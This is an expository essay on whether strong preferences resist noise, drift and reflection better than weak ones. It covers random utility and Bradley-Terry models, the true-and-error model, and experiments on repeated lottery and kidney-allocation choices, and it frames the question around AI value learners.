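# Do Strong Preferences Stay Stable Under Reflection While Weak Ones Drift?

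## What a preference margin is and how it could protect a preference from change

People often choose differently when they face the same choice twice. Researchers have studied this inconsistency since the nineteenth century, first in judgments of weight and brightness, and later in bets, political opinions and wishes about medical treatment. They have repeatedly found that answers flip most often when a person values the two options almost equally. It is harder to tell whether strength also helps a preference last through argument, new information and the passing of years. The question now matters in practice for value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, ratings or statements and act on the result. A value learner could treat people's strongest preferences as close to fixed and their weak ones as negotiable, but this makes sense only if strength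 predicts which preferences last.

Suppose a dog owner answers two questions in March and the same two in April. Would he rather spend a free week in Lisbon or in Porto? Would he sell his dog for $200? In March he picks Lisbon and keeps the dog. In April he picks Porto and keeps the dog. He likes both cities, so the first question was a close call, and the second was not close at all. The quantity that separates the two questions is the preference margin: how much more a person values one option than another. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two options, numbers for how much the person values each, the margin is

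m = u(A) − u(B)

A ranking does not contain the margins. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, give an example with three prizes: a 10% chance of $100, a 50% chance of $40, and a sure $25. Two hypothetical buyers both like the sure $25 most and the 10% chance least. For the buyer who enjoys risk, the sure $25 beats the 50% chance by only 1.9 units of utility, while the 50% chance beats the 10% chance by 17.1. The cautious buyer's gaps are 1.1 and 1.0, so the closer call has moved to the bottom of the ranking. If close calls flip most, these two people will waver over different pairs although they agree on the order. (The units mean nothing across people. A gap of 1.9 for one buyer is not more than a gap of 1.1 for the other.)

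### Why an answer changes

The dog owner may value the two cities in April exactly as he did in March but have answered in a different mood. When answers to the same question vary while the underlying preference stays the same, the variation is called occasion noise. In *Noise*, Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrate the term with a judge who treats the same case differently when tired than when rested.

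His underlying preference may also have drifted, changing gradually in the weeks between, in no particular direction and with no event causing it. Or perhaps a friend told him that Lisbon is unbearably crowded in August. That would be a directed revision, in which an argument, new information, an experience or a frame (the wording or setting of a question) pushes the underlying preference one way.

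Reflection is any process in which a person reconsiders a choice, whether through second thoughts, seeing an inconsistency that someone else has pointed out, or hearing arguments. It can cause a directed revision, or it can leave the margin alone and change only the noise. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues model the second possibility in *Multinomial Logit Processes and Preference Discovery*. In their formula, the probability of a choice depends on utility divided by a noise term, and the noise term varies with the time available to decide while utility stays fixed. If noise falls as time grows, a man who thinks for an hour may reverse a hasty answer even though his preference between the cities hasn't changed. A reversal after reflection is therefore only weak evidence, by itself, that reflection moved the preference.

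### From wavering judgments to a formula

The mathematics of wavering goes back to a psychologist at the University of Chicago. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that people who compare the same two things repeatedly do not always give the same verdict. His examples included handwriting specimens and children's drawings. Each specimen sets off an impression of excellence in the observer, and the impression fluctuates around a most common value. Thurstone called the standard deviation of these fluctuations the discriminal dispersion, and he later wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that it had proved useful for describing the "subjective ambiguity or stability" of each thing people judge. On any one occasion the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression. The distance between two specimens on the scale of excellence is then

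S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The term x₁₂ is the share of judgments in favour of specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so a share of 50% gives 0 and a share of 84% gives 1. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. In the simplest version, Case V, the dispersions are equal and the fluctuations are uncorrelated, so the distance between the specimens is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of their shared dispersion.

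The correlation r matters for everyday choices because a mood can shift a person's opinion of both options together. Thurstone remarked that an observer in a generous mood will see a little more merit in both specimens. Such shifts make a person inconsistent only to the extent that they affect the two options unequally. If a man's gloom about travel lowers his opinion of Lisbon and Porto equally, he will still prefer Lisbon by the same amount.

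Economists later turned the idea into a general tool, the random utility model, in which a person chooses the option whose utility plus a random disturbance is highest. With two options, write ε for the difference between their disturbances. The person chooses A when m + ε is greater than zero, and if ε is symmetric around zero this happens with probability

P(A over B) = F(m)

where F is the distribution function of ε. A larger m leaves less room for the disturbance to tip the choice. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, trace this family of models to Thurstone and report lottery experiments in which people were indeed less consistent closer to indifference. They wrote in answer to a rival account, on which people vary their answers on purpose because they like to randomize. Their participants did sometimes take a coin flip when one was on offer,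 but how they mixed options explicitly did not match the proportions in their repeated answers.

A normal disturbance gives the model that statisticians call probit. Disturbances that follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that describes the largest of many random values, give the Bradley-Terry model, also known for two options as logit. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount that Ernst Zermelo first set it down in 1928, for chess, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each option has a positive strength π, and the chance of choosing A is its share of the total:

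p = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Taking the logarithm of each strength as its utility turns this into

ln(p / (1 − p)) = m, or p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

In a logit model, the log-odds of choosing A equal the margin. Probit and logit models usually fit data about equally well, and little psychological theory supports the exact shape of either. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter call such shapes convenience assumptions.

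Under Bradley-Terry, margins add, so odds multiply. Someone who picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at odds of 4 to 1, should pick A over C at odds of 12 to 1, or about 92% of the time. Margins can therefore be used to predict choices a person has not yet been asked to make, which a choice frequency alone does not allow.

If p is the same on two occasions and the disturbances are independent, the person answers A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and B and then A with the same probability. The chance of two different answers is therefore 2p(1 − p).

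| Margin m (logit) | Chance of choosing the preferred option, p | Chance of different answers on two occasions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 3.5% |

At large margins, the chance that two answers disagree is close to 2e^(−m), so each additional unit of margin divides it by about 2.7. A person with no preference still gives the same answer twice half the time, so two matching answers are weak evidence of a preference. Studies with more repetitions use response stability, which is the share of repeated presentations on which a person gives their most frequent answer. For a margin of 2, it approaches 88% as the number of repetitions increases.

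Real choices violate the assumption of independence. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, review experiments in which people reversed themselves less often between two blocks of questions close together in time than between two blocks further apart. If reversals came only from fresh noise, the gap between blocks would make no difference. Their remedy is to ask each question twice in every session, scattered among others, and to treat a reversal within one brief session as error. If errors occur independently at a rate e, such reversals have probability 2e(1 − e) whichever option the person truly prefers, so their frequency gives an estimate of e. A higher rate of reversals between sessions suggests a true change of preference. Treating every reversal within a session as error is an assumption, since a person can change their mind within an hour, but it lets researchers estimate noise and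 change separately.

### How far a margin protects against drift and directed revision

Let A be the option a person values more at the outset. After a time t the margin is no longer m. It is m + b + w, where b is the net push from arguments and events, negative when it favours B, and w is the accumulated drift. If drift consists of many small independent steps, w averages zero and its variance grows in proportion to time, as v·t. Occasion noise with variance s² comes on top. Variances of independent disturbances add, and with normal disturbances the chance that the person chooses A on the later occasion is

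P(A at time t) = Φ( (m + b) / √(s² + v·t) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The table sets s to 1.

| Margin m | Noise only | Drift with v·t = 3 | Directed shift with b = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% | under 1% |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

A margin of 2 gives 98% here but 88% in the earlier table because the margins are in different units. The disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 here and about 1.8 in the logit model behind the earlier table.

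Drift increases the denominator but doesn't change the numerator, so the chance of choosing A falls slowly toward 50% and never below it. With a margin of 2, the chance falls to 84% when v·t is 3. Doubling the margin to 4 makes that decline take five times as long, until v·t is 15.

A directed shift changes the numerator. If the push against A exceeds the margin, the person will more likely than not switch, and lower noise makes the switch more certain. With m = 2 and b = −3, cutting s from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of keeping A from 16% to 2%, so a clear-headed person who has met a decisive argument will reliably switch. On this model, a margin protects well against noise, less well against drift, and against a directed shift only when it is larger than the shift.

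How well a large margin protects a preference depends on whether b is independent of m, which the formula leaves open. The dog owner might refuse even to consider arguments for selling, in which case m is large and b is small, and both protect his preference. But a large margin can also depend on a single belief. A patient who strongly prefers a drug because she thinks it will cure her may lose the whole margin when she learns that it won't, and the push is then as big as the preference, however strong that was. Researchers use measures of attitude strength, including certainty, importance, extremity and moral conviction, to tell durable attitudes from fleeting ones. Some of these, such as certainty and importance, may track resistance to change better than the margin does.

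### What choices alone cannot reveal

Testing these predictions requires measuring m, but only m/s, the ratio of margin to noise, can be estimated from choices. Bierlaire shows this for logit in *Note on the scale parameter*. A scale parameter multiplies every utility in the formula, and the data determine only the product, so doubling all margins and all noise together leaves each choice probability unchanged. Analysts usually set the parameter to 1, but Bierlaire warns that it still exists even though it can't be identified from the data.

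Two people can each choose A 84% of the time, one with m = 1 and s = 1 and the other with m = 4 and s = 4. Repeating the question any number of times won't distinguish them. But after an argument worth 3 units against A, the first chooses A 2% of the time and the second 60%.

The noise also differs from pair to pair within one person. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, retell an old example about a child who cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, the same as the first but with a bell, and the child still hesitates over the pony. Between the two bicycles the child picks the one with the bell at once. Bradley-Terry cannot reproduce this. If bicycle and pony are level and the bell wins every time, then the belled bicycle should beat the pony every time too. He and Natenzon study a class of models that divides the margin by a distance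 d, a measure of how different the options are:

P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) )

They call the whole ratio "strength of preference", so their term covers more than the margin. Their evidence includes an experiment that Tversky and Russo published in 1969, in which Michigan prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles. For the same difference in area, the inmates were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% when the shapes differed more.

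Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, extend the idea to lotteries, payments spread over time, and goods with several features. In their theory, two options are easy to compare when they have similar features or when one comes close to beating the other in every respect. In their data on goods with several features, people were more than four times as inconsistent on questions where the difference in value was smallest relative to the options' dissimilarity as on questions where it was largest. Part of the apparent strength of a preference therefore comes from how easy the comparison is. The child would choose the bell every time but might give it up on hearing that it rattles.

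A margin estimated from pooled data may reflect differences between people rather than wavering within each person. If 88 people in a hundred always choose A and the other 12 always choose B, a logit model fitted to the group gives a margin of 2, the same as for one person who chooses A 88% of the time. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) list differences between people as one meaning of the random term, along with errors of perception and passing changes in taste. They also stress that without assumptions about the noise, nothing can be inferred about preferences from choices, not even their direction, which stochastic-choice theorists know well but seldom state. For example, suppose the felt difference between x and y is +1 on 80% of occasions and −9 on the other 20%. The person chooses x four times out of five, although the average difference is −1, which favours y.

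The remaining problem is circular reasoning. If a researcher asks a question twenty times, computes a margin from the share of A answers, and then reports that large margins go with stable answers, the result is guaranteed, because a margin estimated from consistency is already a measure of stability. This circularity is as old as the method. Thurstone granted that his scale was "at best an artificial construct", and he spaced it so that the fluctuations would form a normal curve. Fitting a random utility model to all of a person's choices at once is circular in the same way, though less visibly, and a simulation with coin-flip choices, discussed with the experiments on repeated bets, produces the regularity from chance alone. The claim that strong preferences are stable is therefore partly true by construction for occasion noise, but it is an open empirical claim for drift and directed revision.

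Consistency also stops being informative when preferences are strong, which is where a value learner would most like to rely on it. A person with a logit margin of 6 has a 95% chance of giving the same answer twenty times out of twenty, and a person with a margin of 10 has a 99.9% chance. Twenty identical answers hardly distinguish the two, but a push of 8 units would reverse only the first preference. The estimated margin can even become infinite, so Hamilton and colleagues have to assume that no group of options wins every comparison against the rest. The standard estimate gives an infinite margin to an option that a person has never rejected, which reflects a shortage of hard questions rather than the depth of the preference.

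### What a real test needs

A fair test needs a margin estimated from something other than the answers it is used to predict. The most common solution is an out-of-sample test, in which the researcher estimates margins from one set of choices and uses them to predict another. This is possible because margins are additive, so choices between A and B and between B and C can be used to estimate the margin of A over C. As the bicycle and pony example shows, such predictions can go wrong when some pairs are harder to compare than others, so a careful researcher will check for these differences.

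Response times are another source of evidence about the margin, because people generally take longer over close calls. *Time Will Tell* turns this into a criterion that needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. If people answer faster when the felt difference is larger, and x is chosen at least as often as y among the answers given before any cutoff time, no matter where the cutoff is set, then the person values x at least as much as y. In the example with +1 and −9, the rare choices of y would come first, so the criterion would fail and the researcher would know not to infer a preference for x. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses a related model, drift-diffusion, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option. (Here "drift" means the pull of evidence within a single decision, not change over months.) The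 model reduces to logit without response times, but with them even one choice gives a rough estimate of the margin, the decision divided by the time it took, so a choice made in two seconds indicates twice the margin of one made in four.

The test also requires asking the questions again after enough time for drift to show, with some reflection in between. Without reflection, a study measures only the effects of noise and time. Repeating questions within each session helps measure noise, and a comparison group that waits equally long without hearing any arguments helps separate drift from directed revision. Suppose people contradict themselves on 10% of questions within a session, 18% after a month without a debate, and 30% after a month with one, and the extra switches after the debate go mostly in one direction. Noise accounts for the 10%, the rise to 18% looks like drift, and the further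 rise to 30% looks like directed revision. A researcher with independent margins can then check whether each rise occurs mainly on the close calls.

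## Repeated bets and lotteries

Bets are convenient for studying the effect of the margin because an experimenter can improve an offer one cent at a time and keep asking. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee did this in 1951 with small gambles on poker dice. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) reproduces Mosteller and Nogee's best-known curve, which shows the choices of one man. He had a 2/3 chance of winning a prize and a 1/3 chance of losing 5 cents, and he considered each prize between 7 and 16 cents on 14 occasions. He always refused the bet at 7 cents and always accepted it at 16 cents. In between, he accepted more often as the prize rose, and from 9 to 12 cents he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet. Mosteller and Nogee put his point of indifference at 10.6 cents.

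It was hardly in doubt that people accept better offers more often. The curves could not show whether the difference in utility governs how often they waver, which is the harder claim. To convert cents into utilities, Mosteller and Nogee found the offers that each person accepted half the time and interpolated a utility curve from them. A utility difference of zero therefore matched 50% acceptance by construction, as they acknowledged. They also chose which participants' curves to print.

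### Estimating on odd rounds and testing on even ones

Two economists published an out-of-sample test in 2022, using a card game. In each round, a student saw the prize, one card from a red deck and two from a black deck, with each deck numbered 1 to 10. The student could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red one. Suppose the red card is an 8, the black cards are a 2 and a 4, and the prize is 24 cents. Only two of the eight remaining black cards, the 9 and the 10, would win, so the chance is one in four and a fair prize would be 40 cents. A cautious student should pass, though someone who enjoys risk might reasonably bet.

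Ninety-three students played 170 rounds each, with chances of winning from 12.5% to 100% and prizes up to 50% above or below the fair amount. The economists estimated each student's risk aversion from the odd-numbered rounds, assuming a standard one-parameter curve for the utility of money. They used that estimate to compute how much better or worse betting was than passing in each even-numbered round, then swapped the halves and repeated the calculation.

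They counted a choice as an error if it went against the estimated utilities. Students erred on 27% of rounds on average, with individual rates from 10% to 44%. The error rate was close to 50% when betting and passing had almost equal utility, and fell gradually to nearly zero when the difference was largest. Students took about two seconds to decide on average, and took longest when the utilities were close. The results held under other utility curves and assumptions about the noise. Differences in expected value (the average payoff, ignoring attitudes to risk) predicted errors less well and had no systematic relation to response times, so what mattered was how much the options differed in utility for each student.

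The economists used cards to rule out numerical closeness as an explanation. People are slower and less accurate when they compare 6 with 5 than when they compare 9 with 2, and in an ordinary lottery experiment, payoffs that are close in value are usually close as numbers too. In the card game, a black 7 next to a red 8 looks like a near miss and a black 2 does not, but both cards lose and the odds are the same with either. These near misses affected how fast the students answered, but had no reliable effect on their choices once the economists accounted for utility differences.

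The 27% figure somewhat overstates the noise. A student who likes long shots and dislikes even odds might answer every question the same way twice and still be counted as making errors, because a one-parameter curve cannot describe that taste. The finding that errors vary with the margin is more reliable.

A simulation shows why the economists split the rounds. They created 93 simulated players who decided each of the 170 bets by coin flip, estimated utilities from all of each player's choices, and plotted the same choices against those utilities. The plot showed a smooth S-shaped curve, with bets rare where the estimated utility of betting was low and common where it was high. This happened because a coin-flipping player will by luck bet more often on some kinds of round than on others, and the fitting procedure adjusts the player's estimated taste for risk until those rounds look attractive.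 The luck does not carry over to other rounds, so the pattern disappeared when the economists estimated utilities from one half of the random choices and plotted the other half.

### Do people waver on purpose?

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, argue that much inconsistency is intentional, rather than a failure to pick the better option, as assumed so far. Someone torn between a safe lottery and a risky one might prefer a mixture to either. If she is asked to choose three times and the experimenter pays out one randomly chosen answer, she can create a mixture by choosing the safe lottery twice and the risky one once. In one model, such a person is unsure how to value money, so she considers several utility curves and judges each lottery by the least favourable one. If the two lotteries look bad on different curves, a mixture can have a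 better worst case than either. If that is why people waver, their inconsistency reflects a taste for hedging, and it would be a mistake to infer that they only slightly prefer one lottery to the other.

Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten choices between lotteries, three times each, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. Ninety percent changed their answer to at least one question. Later the students faced seven of the choices again, three times in a row, and knew about the repetition in advance. Even then, 71% changed their answer to at least one question, and a changed mood or a lapse of memory is unlikely to explain different answers given a few seconds apart. In a questionnaire, most of those who had switched said they did so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. Some questions also let students pay about 5 cents to have a computer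 flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

When participants wavered, it was almost always on questions that Agranov and Ortoleva classed as hard, in which neither lottery was clearly better. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances and the second paid between 32 and 56. Once they accounted for whether a question was hard or easy, differences in expected utility added little to their predictions, and they concluded that these differences could not explain the pattern.

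Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the "easy" and "hard" labels already reflected the utility difference between the lotteries. The two lotteries differed in expected value by 15 to 60 tokens in the easy questions and by 0 to 7.25 in the hard ones. In the pilot study that Agranov and Ortoleva used to design the questions, people split almost evenly on the hard ones and took a long time to answer them, both signs that the choice was close. When a regression includes both the label and the utility difference, the utility difference therefore explains almost nothing that the label doesn't.

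Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave 103 students in Zurich 37 pairs of lotteries, four times each. Seven pairs were either hard or easy, and the 30 new ones were mostly of intermediate difficulty. They estimated each student's utilities from 20 other pairs. Students chose inconsistently on 50% of the hard pairs, 16% of the new ones and 1.5% of the easy ones. Across the 37 pairs, the difference in estimated utility between the two lotteries had a correlation of 0.71 with consistency.

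The same students then chose, for each pair, among five urns whose four balls represented every possible split between the two lotteries. They picked a mixed urn 25% of the time, again mostly when the choice was close, but its proportions matched their earlier repeated choices in only 15% of those cases. A person who chose at random in those proportions on each of four occasions would match them exactly only about 40% of the time, but 15% is well below even that. In 61% of the cases where students picked a mixed urn, they had earlier chosen the same lottery all four times.

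In a second experiment, with 225 people recruited online, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues halved every payoff in some pairs, which brings the two options closer together. Use of a free coin flip rose slightly, as expected, from 4.7% to 5.5%. In a third experiment, 221 people could delegate some choices to a coin flip that was free or cost between 10 and 50 pence. They took the free flip 12% of the time and the costly ones about 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never paid for a flip. When pairs were repeated without a coin on offer, they reversed their choice on 32% of them. Afterwards, 31 people said they had noticed the repeats and not tried to be consistent, and ten of those mentioned hedging.

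The 56 people who did pay make up 25% of that sample, close to the 29% in Los Angeles. The two sides roughly agree on how many people will ever pay to randomize, but disagree about how much ordinary wavering deliberate randomizing explains. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that the announced repeats are convincing evidence of a taste for mixing when the opportunity is obvious, but say the announcement may also suggest to participants that they ought to vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva concede that they cannot rule out a fresh random disturbance at every question, even between consecutive ones. The urn experiment is the most direct evidence on unannounced repeats, and it supports the noise explanation. On either account, people waver mainly when they find the options almost equally attractive.

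One regular exception is a pair in which one option is better in every respect, as with the belled bicycle. Response stability can then be high even when the margin is tiny. One of the seven original pairs that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reused offered a choice between 98 tokens for certain and 103 tokens for certain. A model with equal noise on every pair predicts frequent mistakes here because the difference in utility is so small, yet only four of the 103 Zurich students gave inconsistent answers.

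### Separating noise from a change of mind

So far, a fixed preference with occasion noise explains most of the wavering. The true-and-error model is designed to test whether preferences also change during an experiment. It extends the idea of asking each question twice within a session. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) describes the model for a choice between X and Y that a person faces twice in each of many sessions.

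In a share p of the sessions the person truly prefers X, and in the rest she truly prefers Y. Whichever it is, each of her two answers is wrong with probability e, independently of the other, because she misreads the question, miscalculates or presses the wrong button. She answers X twice if she prefers X and makes no error, or if she prefers Y and errs both times. The possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

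P(X, X) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(X, Y) = P(Y, X) = e(1 − e)

P(Y, Y) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

As before, the error rate e can be calculated from contradictions within a session. If she contradicts herself in 18% of sessions, e is 10%. The difference between the first and last lines is (2p − 1)(1 − 2e), which can be solved for p once e is known. Under the model, X followed by Y should also be as common as Y followed by X, which can be checked against her choices.

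The table compares two people who each choose X 70% of the time. The first always prefers X but makes an error 30% of the time. The second makes an error 10% of the time but prefers X in three sessions out of four.

| Two answers in one session | Fixed preference, 30% errors | Changing preference, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| X both times | 49% | 61% |
| One of each | 42% | 18% |
| Y both times | 9% | 21% |

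A logit model fitted to the overall share would give both people a margin of 0.85. The second person is quite sure which option she wants within any one session, so 0.85 doesn't describe her preference in either state of mind.

Birnbaum used the model in an online experiment with students who chose between gambles on the colour of a marble. In one set, the options were a sure $8, a gamble that paid $12, $12 or $2, and a gamble that paid $20, $4 or $4. Each participant saw every problem twice in each of 30 short sessions. Birnbaum analysed 22 people, after dropping two whose answers looked random. They reversed themselves on 13.5% of problems within a session and on 18.1% between sessions. Noise alone would therefore produce about three quarters of the reversals between sessions, and the rest point to changes in true preference. For 21 of the 22, reversals were more common the further apart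 two sessions were, which fits a gradual drift in preferences. Birnbaum found evidence of changing true preferences in 14 people.

Some changes were abrupt. One participant at first mostly favoured the gambles with the narrower range of prizes, at least in two of the four sets, but wavered a good deal. Late in the experiment, without being given any argument or new information, this person switched to a different pattern and followed it without exception for the last eight sessions. The new pattern was circular. In each set, the participant preferred the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

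All 30 sessions took place within two hours, so the changes the model detected happened over minutes. Birnbaum built the sets from gambles with similar average payoffs ($8.67, $8 and $9.33 in the example) to look for circular preferences. This left few lopsided choices for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether a large margin would have kept a preference from drifting.

The same data give reason for caution in inferring strong preferences from consistent choices. To check attention, Birnbaum included gambles that were at least as good as the alternative whatever the colour of the marble, such as $10, $9 or $8 against a sure $8. Two participants whose repeated choices matched 99% of the time chose the inferior option on all 60 of these checks. They seem to have been following a rule of always taking the safer-looking option, and someone following a rule can give perfectly stable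 answers without weighing how much better one gamble is than another.

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found signs of such rules in larger numbers. In their first experiment, 155 people answered the same set of lottery questions four times in one sitting. In the second, 28 people answered another set 12 times over three days within a week. Two answers to the same question agreed 81% of the time in the first experiment and 76% in the second. Agreement fell as more rounds separated the two answers, much as in Birnbaum's data, and rose as people gained experience. To check whether people waver because the preceding questions put them in a different frame of mind, Spicer and colleagues repeated the questions in the same order. This made no difference, which suggests that the noise comes mostly from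 within the person.

If practice merely reduced the noise around a fixed preference, choices should have moved closer to what each person valued. Spicer and colleagues found no sign of this. Choices in the first experiment agreed less and less with expected value, a trend that held for 88% of the participants, and in the second they showed no reliable change. Nor did they come reliably closer to the expected utilities that the researchers fitted to each person. People moved toward simple, cautious rules. In the first experiment they increasingly picked the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst prize, and in the second the one whose worst prize was better. Because most participants shifted the same way, this looks less like drift than like a directed revision brought about by experience with the task. (It could also be that people had favoured these rules all along and became better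 at applying them, which Spicer and colleagues leave open.)

In the first experiment, a larger difference in expected value clearly went with more consistent answers. In the second, a conventional significance test found a small effect, but a Bayesian analysis of the same data favoured no effect. Expected value is a crude stand-in for the margin, as the card game showed, so the second result is only weak evidence against the general pattern. It does suggest that the pattern is hard to detect without knowing each person's own utilities.

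### Whether people can report the strength of a preference

Researchers can also ask people how strongly they prefer their choice. Butler and colleagues had 138 people make 100 choices between lotteries, most of which appeared more than once, and mark on a slider whether the one they chose was slightly better, better, much better or very much better. As expected, people's stated preference for a sure payment over a given bet weakened step by step as the payment fell from £10 to £4. Butler and colleagues used the repeats to measure noise in the ratings and average it out, but they did not test whether people more often repeated choices for which they had reported a stronger preference.

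Two findings complicate the use of such ratings. The ratings were themselves noisy, and for some pairs they varied more from one occasion to the next when the stated preference was stronger. People also used the slider to express how certain they were of a choice, even when it mattered little. Almost two thirds of the maximum ratings went to pairs in which one lottery was unambiguously better, though sometimes only slightly. Eight people on average rated a 16% chance of £15 as "very much better" than a 15% chance, a difference worth 15 pence.

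Certainty may be the better predictor of repetition. Koriat (2012), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, asked 41 students in Haifa 60 everyday questions, such as whether they would rather jog or swim, or adopt a dog or a cat. The students answered the whole list five times, over two days a week apart, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Koriat compared their first confidence ratings with their later answers, so the measure did not depend on the consistency it was meant to predict.

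First-round confidence averaged 82 for answers that students repeated at least twice in the next four rounds and 51 for answers they repeated once or never. Students also gave the more stable answers faster, in 4.4 seconds compared with 7.6. When Koriat grouped all first answers into six levels of confidence, the share repeated rose almost consistently with confidence (rank correlation 0.94). That correlation is based on six group averages, so it is weak evidence of how well confidence predicts whether any single answer will be repeated. Students repeated their first answer 97% of the time, and only 17 of the 41 had enough unstable answers to be included in the comparison of confidence scores.

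Confidence also varied between a student's answers to the same question. When a student gave one answer in four rounds and the other in one, confidence averaged 69 for the usual answer and 41 for the unusual one. Koriat proposes that people recall a small sample of considerations each time and feel confident when most of them favor the same option. If a student thinks of swimming and happens to remember a cold pool, she may choose jogging, but less confidently than usual. A low rating can therefore show that a particular answer departs from the person's usual view, which a margin averaged over occasions cannot show.

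### Repetition without reflection

These experiments cannot show what reflection does to a preference, because the only prompt to reconsider was the repeated question. No one gave the participants a reason to change their minds or showed them that two of their choices conflicted, as researchers have done in other lottery experiments. Most sessions lasted between 12 minutes and two hours, and the longest studies covered about a week. In the formula for later choices, the results give good estimates of the noise s, a little evidence about the drift v·t over minutes or days, and almost no evidence about b, the push from arguments and events.

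The small stakes also limit the results. Prizes in the card game were always within 50% of fair, so the expected value of betting never differed from that of passing by more than about 5 cents. Even the "large" margins, where errors almost vanished, were only a few cents. The results show that noise falls gradually as the margin grows, but the preference of the dog owner who refuses $200 is far outside the range tested.

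We also can't tell from how consistently, quickly or confidently someone chooses whether a strong preference rests on a single mistaken belief. A student who misses a card when counting the winning ones may turn down the bet quickly, confidently and every time until a friend points out the mistake.

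## Choosing who gets a kidney, asked again over two weeks

The people in the lottery experiments had little at stake, and most of their answers were matters of taste. Researchers based mainly at Duke University have since asked people to make a more serious, moral choice about which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants faced this choice repeatedly, over days as well as minutes.

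Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to as many as ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each. Most pairs combined features at random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. In Study One, 19 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. Study Two had 52 people and showed each of the six pairs twice per session, so a person who attended all ten sessions judged each of these pairs 20 times.

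The researchers designed three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people. In Study Two, response stability averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the uncontroversial pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the controversial ones. Someone choosing by coin flip would average about 59% over 20 presentations, rather than 50%, because a person's more frequent answer counts as their usual one. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any pair. In Study One, only one of the three pairs meant to divide people really did, and stability on it was 89.7%.

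Careless clicking explains little of this inconsistency. In Study Two, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. The amount of information can't be the main reason either. One uncontroversial pair differed on all five features, as the controversial pairs did, and people still gave the same answer 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave it, and people also slow down on close decisions.

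For one controversial pair of patients, 53% of choices went to one and 47% to the other. But individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so most of the split came from people disagreeing with each other.

### Scoring two patients

To estimate margins, Boerstler and colleagues assumed that each person gives every feature a weight, adds up each patient's weighted features, and chooses between the patients based on their totals, as the Bradley-Terry model describes. The table applies this model to one of the controversial pairs in Study Two. The patients come from the study, but the weights belong to an imaginary participant.

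| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | +5 | 0.2 | +1.0 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Weekly working hours after transplant | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| Obesity (steps above normal weight) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

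The contributions add up to a margin of 1.2, so this participant should choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77% of the time. In one of the uncontroversial pairs, A would gain 20 years of life and B only 5, A has two dependents and B none, and A has waited two years longer. A is also slimmer, and only working hours favour B, by 10 a week. The same weights give a margin of 5.3, so the participant should choose A 99.5% of the time.

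If the participant comes to think that waiting time matters three times as much, the margin on the controversial pair falls from 1.2 to zero, and the participant no longer prefers either patient. The margin on the uncontroversial pair rises to 6.5. Almost any sensible change in the weights would leave the choice on that pair unchanged, because nearly every feature favors the same patient. In the other two uncontroversial pairs of Study Two, no feature favors the less popular patient. These pairs are like the two bicycles that differ only in that one has a bell, so we can't infer from their 99% stability how stable a strong preference would be with weighty considerations on the other side.

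People can also answer such lopsided pairs consistently when they hardly want to act on their preference. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) let some participants flip a coin to decide who received the kidney. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, participants who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin chose to do so. Judging from the forced choices alone, one drink a week would seem decisive.

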